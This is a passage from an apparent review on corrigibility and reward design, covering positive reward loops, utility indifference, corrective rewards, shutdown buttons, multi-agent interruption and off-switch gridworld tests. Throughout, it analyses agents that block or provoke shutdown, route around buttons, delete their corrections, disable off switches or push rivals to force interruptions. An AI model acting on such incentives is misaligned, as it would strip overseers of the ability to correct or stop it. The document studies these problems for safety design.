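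Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner that an action was right, not to give the learner a quantity to accumulate. A teacher with this aim has no reason to worry about loops, because a second "yes, that's right" adds no instruction.

The programs that treated feedback as evidence start with a set of policies that the teacher might want, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. One program starts by treating all 2,592 possible policies for the garden as equally likely. The other considers only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile had a fixed reward of −1, 0 or 1. In the first program, each instance of praise multiplies the odds that the action was correct by about 2.7, and each scolding divides them by the same amount. After a trip round the six-step loop, either program assigns a higher probability to the three steps along the path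 being correct, and a lower probability to the turn into the garden being correct. The total score for the trip plays no part in the calculation, so it doesn't lead the program to repeat the loop.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already built learners that treated human feedback as discrete messages and allowed for differences in teaching strategy, such as what a trainer means by giving no feedback. In related work on punishment between people, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that carries a message but imposes no loss to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

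The message theory doesn't fully explain how people use praise. If feedback were an arbitrary code, teachers could just as well use shocks to mean "right", and Ho and colleagues accept that praise probably works as a signal partly because it is pleasant. Their simple model also doesn't predict that people will praise a dog less as it improves, or that many will praise a step along the path in the wrong direction. They didn't test whether real children or dogs exploit such loops, but they argue that both are good at maximising rewards, so ordinary teaching would fail much more often than it seems to if learners took praise purely as a reward.

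### Positive circuits and short-sighted learners

Engineers who trained programs on human feedback had run into the same loops. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone called this the *positive circuits* problem and traced it to trainers' habit of giving more praise than criticism. In two earlier experiments on training programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than criticism.

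If most feedback is positive, some loop that returns the agent to the same place will probably have a positive total reward. Without discounting, repeating that loop forever yields infinite reward, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is still worth about 50.

Knox and Stone tested this with 42 people who trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 tiles, using one key for reward and one for punishment. The robot's discount factor was 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and the success rate fell as the factor rose. The researchers then examined the robot's learned model of each trainer's feedback and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 models. Trainers whose robots had higher discount factors succeeded only if they praised sparingly, and one of them remarked that only the punishment key seemed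 to work.

The remedy was to discount future feedback heavily, if necessary with a factor of 0, which makes the robot consider only the feedback it expects for its next action. In the garden, a teacher can safely praise correct steps if the dog's discount factor is below about 0.82, because the dog then prefers the treats at the house to another trip round the loop. If the teacher praises every step onto the path, the factor has to be below 0.5. Researchers working with human feedback had mostly used unusually low factors already, though Knox and Stone say nobody had pointed out the pattern.

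The drawback of this remedy is that the learner can't work out what the task is for. With a discount factor of 0, it can learn from feedback which action to take on each tile, but it can't use a reward at the goal to find its own way there, so the trainer has to teach every step.

Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, measured this cost while testing another way to deal with circuits. They made the maze continuous, so that reaching the water sent the robot back to the start and later rewards still counted. Finishing the task then no longer cut off the supply of praise. In the garden, a dog that returns to the start each time it enters the house can earn about 12.3 by walking home again and again, compared with 5.4 for the four-step loop and 10.0 for pacing. (If the teacher only praises the dog for entering the house and gives no treats, walking home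 is also worth 10.0, and the dog has no reason to prefer it to pacing.)

In the continuous maze, robots with a factor of 0.99 learned about as well as short-sighted ones and coped better with changes. The researchers started the robots that had learned the route from ten different tiles off it. Of the 19 with a factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from every tile. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found a way round it. Only 1 of the 14 with a factor of 0.9 did, and none with a lower factor did.

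This alternative worked because the robot could recalculate the value of every tile about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large environment. When Knox and Stone used a planner that mainly updated tiles near the robot, it took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the planner that updated every tile. They suspect that praise made familiar tiles look better than unexplored ones, whose values were still zero, so the robot stayed near where it had already been.

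### Judging a step against the learner's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed that people judge an action by comparing it with what the learner would normally do. The same step might then earn warm praise from a beginner's teacher and nothing from an expert's. They model this judgement as the *advantage* of an action:

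A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of state s under the learner's current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. A positive advantage means the action was better than usual.

In the garden example, suppose the only reward is 1 for entering the house, and the dog already knows the way. With a discount factor of 0.95, the four path tiles before the house have values of 0.86, 0.90, 0.95 and 1. A correct step then has an advantage of zero. For the third step, this is 0.95 × 1 − 0.95 = 0. If the dog would normally step straight back out of the garden, turning into it from the last path tile has an advantage of 0.95 × 0.95 − 1, or about −0.1. The dog no longer earns anything by going around the six-step loop, because none of its steps has a positive advantage.

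For any fixed policy, the advantage of a move with a deterministic outcome is R + γV(s′) − V(s), where R is the task's own reward. This equals the task reward plus a potential-based shaping reward that uses each state's value as its potential. The value terms telescope, so a loop can't raise the learner's total return unless the task itself rewards it.

But the learner's policy changes during training, and so does the teacher's opinion of it. Bahrpeyma lists live human feedback as a kind of shaping that can change during learning. If a teacher uses their latest opinion to judge the states at both the start and end of a step, this creates the mismatch described earlier for changing potentials, so the values no longer cancel across steps.

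Suppose a teacher thinks the dog usually gets lost, and so gives the four path tiles values of only 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. A perfect walk home then earns a discounted total of 0.76 in praise, but it earns nothing from a teacher who thinks the dog is an expert. An expert dog loses only about 0.1 each time it steps into the garden and back. If three such lapses made the teacher think the dog had forgotten the way, the dog could give up less than 0.3 and then earn 0.76 for "relearning" the route. Teachers do notice changes in ability. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with the scripted dog, people's daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability.

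MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH, does not give the learner this incentive. It uses each judgement to make the judged action more or less likely, and doesn't have the learner maximise the sum of future judgements. Whether the learner has the incentive therefore depends on how it uses the feedback as well as on how people give it.

It also isn't clear that people judge this way. Praise shrank in the experiments by Ho and colleagues, which fits the theory, but a correct step still earned about 0.43 after seven perfect days, when the theory predicts zero. The theory also predicts no praise for a dog that always paces up and down the path, because an action that a learner always takes is never better than usual. But participants kept praising return-maximising dogs for steps along the path, which is why those dogs kept pacing.

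## A drinks robot compensated for one change of goal

The bicycle's bonus and the dog's praise were used to teach a task. Researchers have also proposed giving an agent a corrective reward to compensate it when its designers replace its goal.

### Why an agent resists or seeks a new goal

The office robot had a motive to block a change to its reward, because its behaviour after the change would earn nothing under the old reward. Most goals give an agent such a motive. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that an agent has this motive even if it knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' corrections despite this motive.

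The incentive can also work in the opposite direction. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) borrows an example from a comedy sketch, in which an agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It gives each a probability of one half, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can ask for guidance first, and it already knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, each worth half a point to an undecided agent, and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could produce three cakes or one death instead, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, and the agent would make sacrifices to get an answer.

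Soares and colleagues study a simpler change of goal, in which a button switches the agent from its normal goal to one that rewards only shutting down. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth c, and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 5 + c/2. If it spends 1 point to make sure nobody presses the button, it gets 9, which is better than leaving the button alone when c is below 8. If it provokes a press, it gets c, which is better when c is above 10.

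A shutdown reward between 8 and 10 removes both motives, but the safe range shrinks as interference reduces the agent's reward by less. If preventing a press reduces it by only 0.1, the range runs from 9.8 to 10. A fixed reward can also fall outside the safe range when the agent's circumstances change. As Soares and colleagues note, an agent that wins the lottery gains a reason to keep the button from being pressed, and an agent that suffers a loss gains a reason to press it.

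### Paying the difference

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on the agent's situation. Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard with a finger on a detonator. An AI planning to turn against humanity would normally take control of the detonator or the guard first. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so, and the guard could still stop it. The designers can arrange this without understanding the AI's goal, because they only need to adjust the value it gives to one event.

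The same idea works for a change from an old reward R to a new reward R′. Just after the change, the agent receives a corrective reward

C = V(R) − V(R′)

Here V(R) is the total return the agent would expect under the old reward if it had kept that reward and continued to act as well as possible. This total includes anything the agent has already earned or lost. V(R′) is the total return the agent expects under the new reward, given what it will actually do from now on. Adding V(R) compensates the agent for the value it gives up, and subtracting V(R′) takes away the value it gains. An agent that gives up 10 and gains 4 receives 6. The compensation is negative when the gain is larger, so an agent that gives up 4 and gains 10 loses 6.

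After the change, the agent's score is R′ plus C, which averages V(R′) + V(R) − V(R′) = V(R). The agent therefore expects the same total with or without the change. Its own estimator produces both forecasts, V(R) and V(R′), so an agent that could alter its estimator might raise its compensation that way.

### Wristbands at the door

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot at a concert venue that sells alcohol. Half of the people who arrive are 18 or over, and a person's appearance correctly indicates whether they are with probability 2/3. At the door, the robot can give someone an "18 AND OVER" wristband, refuse one, or check the person's ID. An ID check shows for certain whether the person is 18 or over, but the robot loses 1 point for making it. If the robot decides without a check, there is a 1% chance that a human later checks the ID, corrects any mistake and penalizes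 the robot 1 point.

Later the same robot works at the bar. It earns 1 point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

For the door job alone, the best policy is to give wristbands to people who look old enough. A third of those decisions are wrong and the human catches 1% of the mistakes, so the expected fine is 1/300 per person. Giving everyone a wristband raises the expected fine to 1/200, because half of the decisions are then wrong.

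But the robot can sell a drink to everyone who has a wristband. Under the careful policy, half of the people have one, and the robot expects 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300 per person. If it gives everyone a wristband, 199 out of 200 people keep theirs, and it expects 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100. It therefore gives everyone a wristband, for much the same reason that the office robot spilled water before cleaning.

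Suppose the designers treat the move to the bar as a change of goal and apply the corrective reward between the two jobs. By then the robot can gain nothing more from the door job, so V(R) is 0, or −1 if the human has fined the robot. V(R′) is 1 if the person has a wristband, and so will get a drink, and 0 otherwise. If the robot gave someone a wristband and nobody fined it, the correction is 0 − 1 = −1, which the reward for selling the drink only cancels. If the human fined the robot and took the wristband away, the correction is −1 − 0 = −1 and no drink follows.

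| What the robot does at the door | Expected total without the correction | Expected total with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gives wristbands to people who look old enough | 0.497 | −0.003 |
| Gives everyone a wristband | 0.990 | −0.005 |
| Checks every ID | −0.500 | −1.000 |

The correction cancels everything the robot could gain from extra wristbands. Policies then differ only in how much reward they lose on the door job, and the careful policy loses the least. At the bar, the robot still serves everyone who has a wristband, because the charge has already been deducted and the robot can only earn it back by selling the drink.

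Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a theorem about any agent that receives this correction, which they call a *reward transitioning agent*. Before the change, the agent follows the best policy for the old reward, because the expected R′ cancels against −V(R′), leaving V(R), which the agent can raise only by doing well under the old reward. After the change, it follows the best policy for the new reward, because C is a fixed number once the agent has received it, so the agent can improve its score only through R′. The theorem covers one agent and one change, and it requires the correction to use the same model of the world that the agent uses to choose its actions.

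Before the change, the agent behaves as if no change were coming. Armstrong shows that this can waste opportunities. Suppose an agent can gain 1 point under its present goal by acting now, or 2 by acting later, after its goal has changed. It waits, but after the change it no longer has any reason to act, so it gains neither. It would also sacrifice anything its future goal values for a tiny gain under the present one. Armstrong considers this a necessary part of indifference, though possibly an undesirable one.

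### A detour around the button

The timing of the compensation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an agent that learns what a human values from the human's instructions. The agent can choose a safe option, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error makes the agent count the −50 as +54.

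The risky option passes through a "button state", where the human can order a shutdown and the agent always obeys. The designers compensate the agent for shutting down with whatever reward it would have expected from that state onward. This makes shutting down as good as continuing, but only once the agent has reached the button state.

Carey then adds a detour that leads to the risky outcome without passing the button. If the detour gives the agent slightly less reward than the normal route, the agent stays on the normal route and the human can stop it. With the right instructions, the human then gets 0.9 points on average. If the detour instead brings a small gain, for instance because the agent can use the button's parts for something else, a faulty agent takes it and the human can't stop it. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the human's average score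 by 2.5 points. Since the human can never get more than 2, the expected result is negative whatever instructions the human gives.

The designers could instead base the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, so that the detour was no better than the button. Carey objects that the agent would then be indifferent between the two, so its reward would no longer determine what it does. The agent could let the human break ties, but it would then defer to the human whenever its actions affected the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

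The detour doesn't contradict the theorem. Compensation removes the agent's motive to fight the button but gives it no reason to protect the button. An agent that acts as if no change were coming can use the button only for its parts, and Armstrong had already remarked that an indifferent AI might dismantle it for raw materials.

The same is true of anything else that matters only after the change. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for construction machines and could include a feature that makes them stop safely in a shutdown. Suppose including the feature lowers utility by 0.01 under the agent's normal goal, while leaving it out lowers utility by 1,000 under the shutdown goal. The agent leaves it out, because the compensation for a shutdown rises by 1,000 and cancels the loss.

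### Pressing the button after bad luck

The compensation depends on what the agent "would have" earned without the change, which can be calculated in more than one way. The formula in *Corrigibility* uses the agent's average normal return in the cases where nobody presses the button, and the agent may be able to influence which cases those are.

In an example by Soares and colleagues, an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average return when it is unpressed is 10. After tails, the agent receives 10 as compensation for the normal return it has supposedly lost. The arm does not affect the coin, but it raises the agent's expected total from 5 to 10. Building the arm is therefore positioning, since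 the entire gain comes from the compensation.

An exchange in the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference* applies this trick to a change of goal. An AI that values paperclips builds a sub-agent and then goes to sleep. The sub-agent receives 1 to 10 units of resources, with each number equally likely, and can make one paperclip per unit. It can instead press a button that makes the AI value staples, and then make 42 staples. If the sub-agent never presses the button, the AI's expected score is 5.5.

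Suppose the AI designs the sub-agent to press the button only when it receives 5 units or fewer. The button then stays unpressed only when there are 6 to 10 units, which make 8 paperclips on average. The AI's expected score is

½ × 8 + ½ × (42 − 42 + 8) = 8

The first term covers the cases with plenty of resources. In the other cases, the AI gains 42 from the staples, loses the 42 it expected from them, and receives 8 for the paperclips it has given up. But with so few resources, the sub-agent could have made only 3 paperclips on average.

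The reply in the exchange is that pressing the button should have a small chance of failing. The compensation then comes from the cases in which the sub-agent pressed the button and it failed. In those cases there are 1 to 5 units, so the AI receives 3 for the lost paperclips instead of 8:

½ × 8 + ½ × (42 − 42 + 3) = 5.5

The AI no longer gains from the trick, because it can choose when the sub-agent presses the button but not when the button fails. Armstrong recommended in 2010 that the failure depend on something like a quantum measurement, so that the AI can't change the probability of failure. The failure must also remain possible, because if the AI learned in advance that the button couldn't fail, the formula would divide zero by zero.

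A drawback of this repair is that the AI now acts as if the button will always fail. One participant in the exchange points out that the AI will accept a bet, at any odds, that it will never come to value staples. It would lose the bet only if the change went through, and its compensation would then cover the loss.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares utility indifference with *causal indifference*, a method Taylor proposed in 2016. A causally indifferent agent considers two worlds, one where an outside intervention sets the human's instruction to "continue" and one where it sets the instruction to "shut down". The agent maximises the sum of its normal return in the first world and its shutdown return in the second. It can't make either world more likely, so it has no reason to influence the instruction, but it has a reason to prepare for both. In the construction example,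 it would accept a loss of 0.01 to make the machines stop safely.

Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the human well informed. Carey and Everitt prove that both can produce an agent that shuts down when it should, but they must assume that an indifferent agent will leave the human able to recognise when a shutdown is needed. For utility indifference, they must also assume that the agent can still shut down after anything it does in pursuit of its normal goal. The construction example violates that assumption if the machines keep running.

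### An agent with no reason to keep its correction

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that their corrective reward is unstable, because an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. With the correction, the agent expects exactly as much reward as it would if its old goal never changed, so it has no reason to protect the correction. If the correction disappeared but the goal still changed, the robot at the door would again do best by giving everyone a wristband.

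Their suggested remedy is to take away slightly less than the full value of the new goal:

C = V(R) − (1 − ε)V(R′)

The agent then keeps a small share, ε, of what it earns under the new goal, so it has a reason to keep the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it would probably still behave as the theorem describes.

In the wristband example, that share has to be tiny. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young raises the expected fine by 1/300, but raises the chance of selling a drink by 297/300. The robot therefore hands over the wristband once ε is greater than 1/297, or about a third of 1%. With a share of 1%, it would give everyone a wristband again. The limit is low because the human checks so few people, and more frequent checks would make a larger share safe.

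### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) also compensates the agent, but at every step. The designers first give the agent a way to refuse changes to its goal without penalty. They then reward each action with the return the agent predicts, under its original goal, for taking that action and refusing any change. If the agent accepts changes, it receives the same amount plus a small bonus.

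Suppose an action is worth 10 if the agent completes it, but the human will order the agent to stop. Unplugging the off switch first subtracts 1 from that value, and the bonus for accepting changes is 0.1.

| What the agent does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Acts and refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Acts and agrees to stop if asked | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplugs the switch, acts and would refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
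| Unplugs the switch, acts and would agree to stop | 9 | 9.1 |

Since the agent loses nothing by refusing, it has no reason to give up reward to unplug the switch. The bonus then makes agreeing better than refusing. The transformed agent uses a discount factor of 0, as some of Knox and Stone's robots did, but it can still pursue distant goals because its reward already includes predictions about the future. It also receives the reward before it acts, so an action that altered its forecasts would come too late to raise that reward.

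The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept a change, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. In one of Hudson's experiments, a bonus for actually changing led agents to seek the change. The agent moved around a grid and earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit from then on. Agents with a large bonus for receiving the update often ignored a ripe fruit next to them and went after a supervised unripe one. These agents had learned positioning through training. The transformed agents stayed closest to the behaviour of agents trained without any updates.

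In a second grid, agents were supposed to accept a legitimate shutdown signal and disable an illegitimate one. The transformed agents usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. Hudson has tested the method only in these two small grids and describes the results as preliminary.

The guarantee also assumes that the original goal does not include its own preservation, and that the agent's goal does not affect how the world responds to its actions, except through the chance that a change fails to take effect. The designers must give the agent a way to refuse changes without any loss. They must also ensure that interfering with the signals for a change always leaves the agent worse off, because otherwise it has no reason to avoid interfering. An extension covers any new agents that the agent creates, but the designers must know which actions create them.

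Other proposals do not use compensation. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Together with some other conditions, this makes an agent ignore how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time, which is meant to remove its reason to resist shutdown. Hudson objects that such an agent's choices could depend heavily on what it expects in very unlikely cases, which could make it perform badly or resist correction.

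Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (February 2026) criticised utility indifference because it doesn't ensure honesty or the safety of sub-agents. Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives, in order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure of deference, honesty or caution. The agent scores +1 on the first objective if it waits for the human's approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. It receives no compensation for a shutdown, but it would lose more by acting without approval than it could gain from the task.

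This works only if the task reward has an upper limit, since a large enough reward could otherwise outweigh the other objectives. Nayebi also assumes that every sub-agent inherits all five objectives. The proof that the human benefits assumes that the human is vigilant, always ordering a shutdown when continuing has a worse expected result. Because the agent waits for approval whenever it can, it gives up much of the autonomy that Carey wanted to preserve.

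The guarantee for tasks with many steps has the stricter condition that each of the proof's three safety margins must be greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. Here γ is the discount factor, and the task's weight is multiplied by the limit on its reward in the sum. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. At γ = 1/9, a reward two steps away counts for little more than 1% of its full value, so the guarantee doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead.

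## Racing cars compensated for repeated interruptions

The compensation for the drinks robot covers one agent whose goal changes once. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, extended it to several agents whose goals may change at every step, using a construction developed with Henrik Åslund. One reason for the extension is that designers are unlikely to get a goal right in two tries. Another is that an agent compensated for its own interruptions may still gain by causing another agent's.

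In Armstrong's example, two self-driving cars train for a race in the tropics, but their training track is cold and ice sometimes forms on it. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and replace its reward for winning with a flat reward of zero, so it has no reason to resist. They also compensate it for the change, to keep it from learning ways of avoiding ice that would be counterproductive in the real race.

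Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and the cars are evenly matched, so each has an expected reward of 0. If Car 2 forces Car 1 onto the ice, the controllers brake Car 1 and Car 2 is certain to win. Car 1's expected reward was 0 from the race and is still 0 from its flat reward, so its compensation happens to be zero and it loses nothing. Car 2's expected reward rises from 0 to 1, so it learns to push, and after a while Car 1 learns to do the same.

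Car 2 receives no corrective reward under this scheme, but it benefits because the scheme removes Car 1's motive to stay off the ice. The scheme also makes a pushing contest attractive to both cars. If each is equally likely to push first, each expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, compared with 0 from a clean race.

### A correction whenever anyone's reward changes

In the general construction, a set of switches that all the agents can see determines every agent's reward function at each step. In the race, the switches show which cars the controllers are braking. Whenever the switches change, every agent receives a corrective reward

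C = V(old set) − V(new set)

V(old set) is the reward the agent would expect from then on if the previous reward functions stayed in force permanently and all the agents played optimally for them. V(new set) is the same forecast for the new reward functions. Each forecast uses the agent's own reward function but also depends on how the other agents will behave under theirs. Car 2 therefore receives a correction when the controllers brake Car 1, even though Car 2's reward function hasn't changed.

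Suppose the controllers release Car 1 once it is clear of the ice, and Car 2 has a 95% chance of winning at that point. Car 2's expected reward from the race is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and Car 1's is −0.9. The release is another change, so both cars receive a second correction.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction when the controllers brake Car 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Correction when they release it | 0 − (−0.9) = 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
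| Expected result of the race | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Car 2 no longer gains by pushing, and by symmetry neither does Car 1. If pushing has any disadvantage for the car that does it, such as a little lost speed, that car now ends up worse off. In Armstrong's own figures, losing the race counts as 0 and Car 1 has a 60% chance of winning. Braking Car 1 then brings corrections of 0.6 for Car 1 and −0.6 for Car 2, which again cancel the changes in the cars' expected rewards.

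Armstrong proves the general result by working backwards from the last step, assuming no discounting. At each step, an agent's reward comes from the function in force one step earlier, plus a correction for any change. At the last step there are no later rewards to forecast, so both forecasts and the correction are zero. One step before the end, each agent therefore has only one reward left to earn, given by the function in force at that step, so it does best by acting optimally for the current set.

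Now go back one more step. Call the current set A and the next step's set B. The agent will receive a reward r under A, then the correction V(A) − V(B), and after that it expects V(B), as the argument has just shown. The total is

r + [V(A) − V(B)] + V(B) = r + V(A)

The agent now expects what it would get if A stayed in force, regardless of B, so it acts optimally for A. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start. So at every step, each agent follows the best policy for the current reward functions and expects what it would get if they never changed again.

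If the agent is switched from A to B and straight back to A, the corrections are V(A) − V(B) and V(B) − V(A), which sum to zero. If time passes between the switches, the forecasts change and the corrections no longer fully cancel. Car 2's two corrections sum to −0.9, which offsets the lead it built up while Car 1 was braking.

The correction resembles potential-based shaping, with the negative of the agent's value as the potential. But shaping applies to every move and provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so it could not have stopped the pushing. The correction applies only when the switches change. It removes what an agent could gain by causing such a change and keeps the rewards for driving well.

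### What the corrections leave in place

The values in the table are calculated as if the ice alone doesn't affect the odds. Both forecasts in the formula are made after the push, when Car 1 is already on the ice. Suppose a skidding car would lose three times out of four even if nobody braked it. V(old set) for Car 2 is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, its correction for the braking is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and pushing is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The correction removes only Car 2's gain from the brakes, so Car 2 keeps its gain from the ice.

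In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) found a similar limit when simulating the correction for a single agent. The agent runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public presses a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can give up a tenth of a step's output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbied for a later press whenever it had any lobbying power. With a correction equal to the old value minus the new one, it did not lobby in this basic version of the factory at any of the five levels of lobbying power Holtman shows.

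But the correction didn't remove incentives already in the original reward. The corrected agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so also raised that step's output by 1%, and left it alone when doing so lowered output by 1%. The agent would also delete its own correction for a bribe of six petrol cars, but not for four. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, the bribe had to be about 5,000 cars. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) develops a safety layer that lets people keep improving an agent's goal.

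Commenting on Armstrong's post, David Manheim described the racing cars as a case of a wider problem, in which designers get each agent right separately but the agents still corrupt the overall design by exploiting one another. The fault in this example was obvious enough to patch, but Manheim knew of no general way to notice such faults. Armstrong replied that ordinary indifference had done what it was designed to do, and that "mutual indifference has to be specifically designed for", as the new construction does.

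Manheim agreed that this was a step in the right direction, but objected that it assumed away several hard problems. The first is what "optimal" means when several agents are choosing at once. Armstrong allows any definition under which each agent can compute its optimal policy and can't improve on it by switching. One candidate is a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to the others'. But a game can have several equilibria. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, so a forecast of the outcome depends on which equilibrium they expect.

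The designers must also know a lot about every agent. If a third car joined the race and the corrections for the first two ignored its reward, those two could gain by pushing it onto the ice. Manheim added that anyone who can compute another agent's reward function could plausibly hijack that agent.

The last objection is that V(old set) depends on how the other agents would behave with goals they no longer have. If Car 2 predicts that Car 1's brakes would stay on under the old set, it expects 1 under both sets. Its correction is then zero, and it keeps the full gain from pushing. Armstrong acknowledges in the post that the formula includes "a whole theory of counterfactuals", but doesn't choose one. The exchange ends with Manheim's list.

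*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses uncertainty instead of compensation. Its agents are unsure which game they are playing and how rational the human is, and in some special cases this uncertainty is enough to make them accept human control.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

An agent needs compensation for interruptions only if they affect what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes in therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to bring in the outside boxes first.

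Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should temporarily override the agent's actions, as if the agent had decided to follow a different policy. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, the policy it learns approaches the best one for a world with no further interruptions. The agent must at first ignore some interruptions, because an agent that people always stopped in the same place could never learn what lies beyond it. The chance that the agent obeys an interruption then rises towards 1.

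Whether a learner meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. After each step, Q-learning adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, which an interruption may have forced.

In Orseau and Armstrong's proof, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one state, or 1 per step by moving between two. With a discount factor of 0.5, these are worth 1.8 and 2. Suppose humans interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second state, and it earns nothing on interrupted steps. Moving is then worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay put, while Q-learning still values moving at 2. A variant called Safe Sarsa fixes this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed action.

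*Indifference and compensatory rewards* explains this result through the compensation, which is the agent's old value minus its new one. An interruption changes the agent's policy but not its reward. A learner like Q-learning gives the same value whichever policy it is following, so the compensation is zero.

With several learners, this protection can fail. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a crash. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by tailgating, even though it loses a little reward for following too closely. If Adam then needs to slow down for snow, he can't do so safely. Bob's car learns this behavior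 entirely from Adam's interruptions, since Bob never interrupts it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by two conditions. The agents must keep trying every action in every state, and the way they update their estimates after a given state and action must not depend on how likely interruptions are. The definition does not require each agent to approach its best policy, because that policy depends on the other agents and learning may never settle.

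Q-learners meet this definition if they see every agent's actions and keep an estimate for each combination, but not if they see only their own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. If interruptions often force the second agent to choose 1, the first learns that choosing 0 rarely earns a point, but can't tell that interruptions are the reason. The remedy is to signal to every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and have them all discard that step. Even then, if there are several possible equilibria, interruptions may still influence which one the agents reach.

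### Tests with an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two neural-network learners in a small simulated warehouse. The route to the goal passes through a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. A detour leads over a button that disables the interruptions. A2C, which learns from the actions it takes, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extended form of Q-learning, did not, though the researchers had to make sure it updated its estimate for the action the interruption imposed, not the one it had chosen.

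*Off-policy* methods such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, while *on-policy* methods learn about the policy they follow. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that this difference doesn't explain which agents resist interruption, although it had seemed to. They ran two on-policy versions of Sarsa in a similar grid. The version that learned from the agent's intended next action, as Safe Sarsa does, left the off switch alone, and the version that learned from the executed action disabled it. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by their total reward, also disabled it. Each test had only one learner, so the results don't show whether cars would stop pushing each other.

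Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. In another grid, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. The learners that left the off switch alone drank the whisky because they also ignored this change to their actions.

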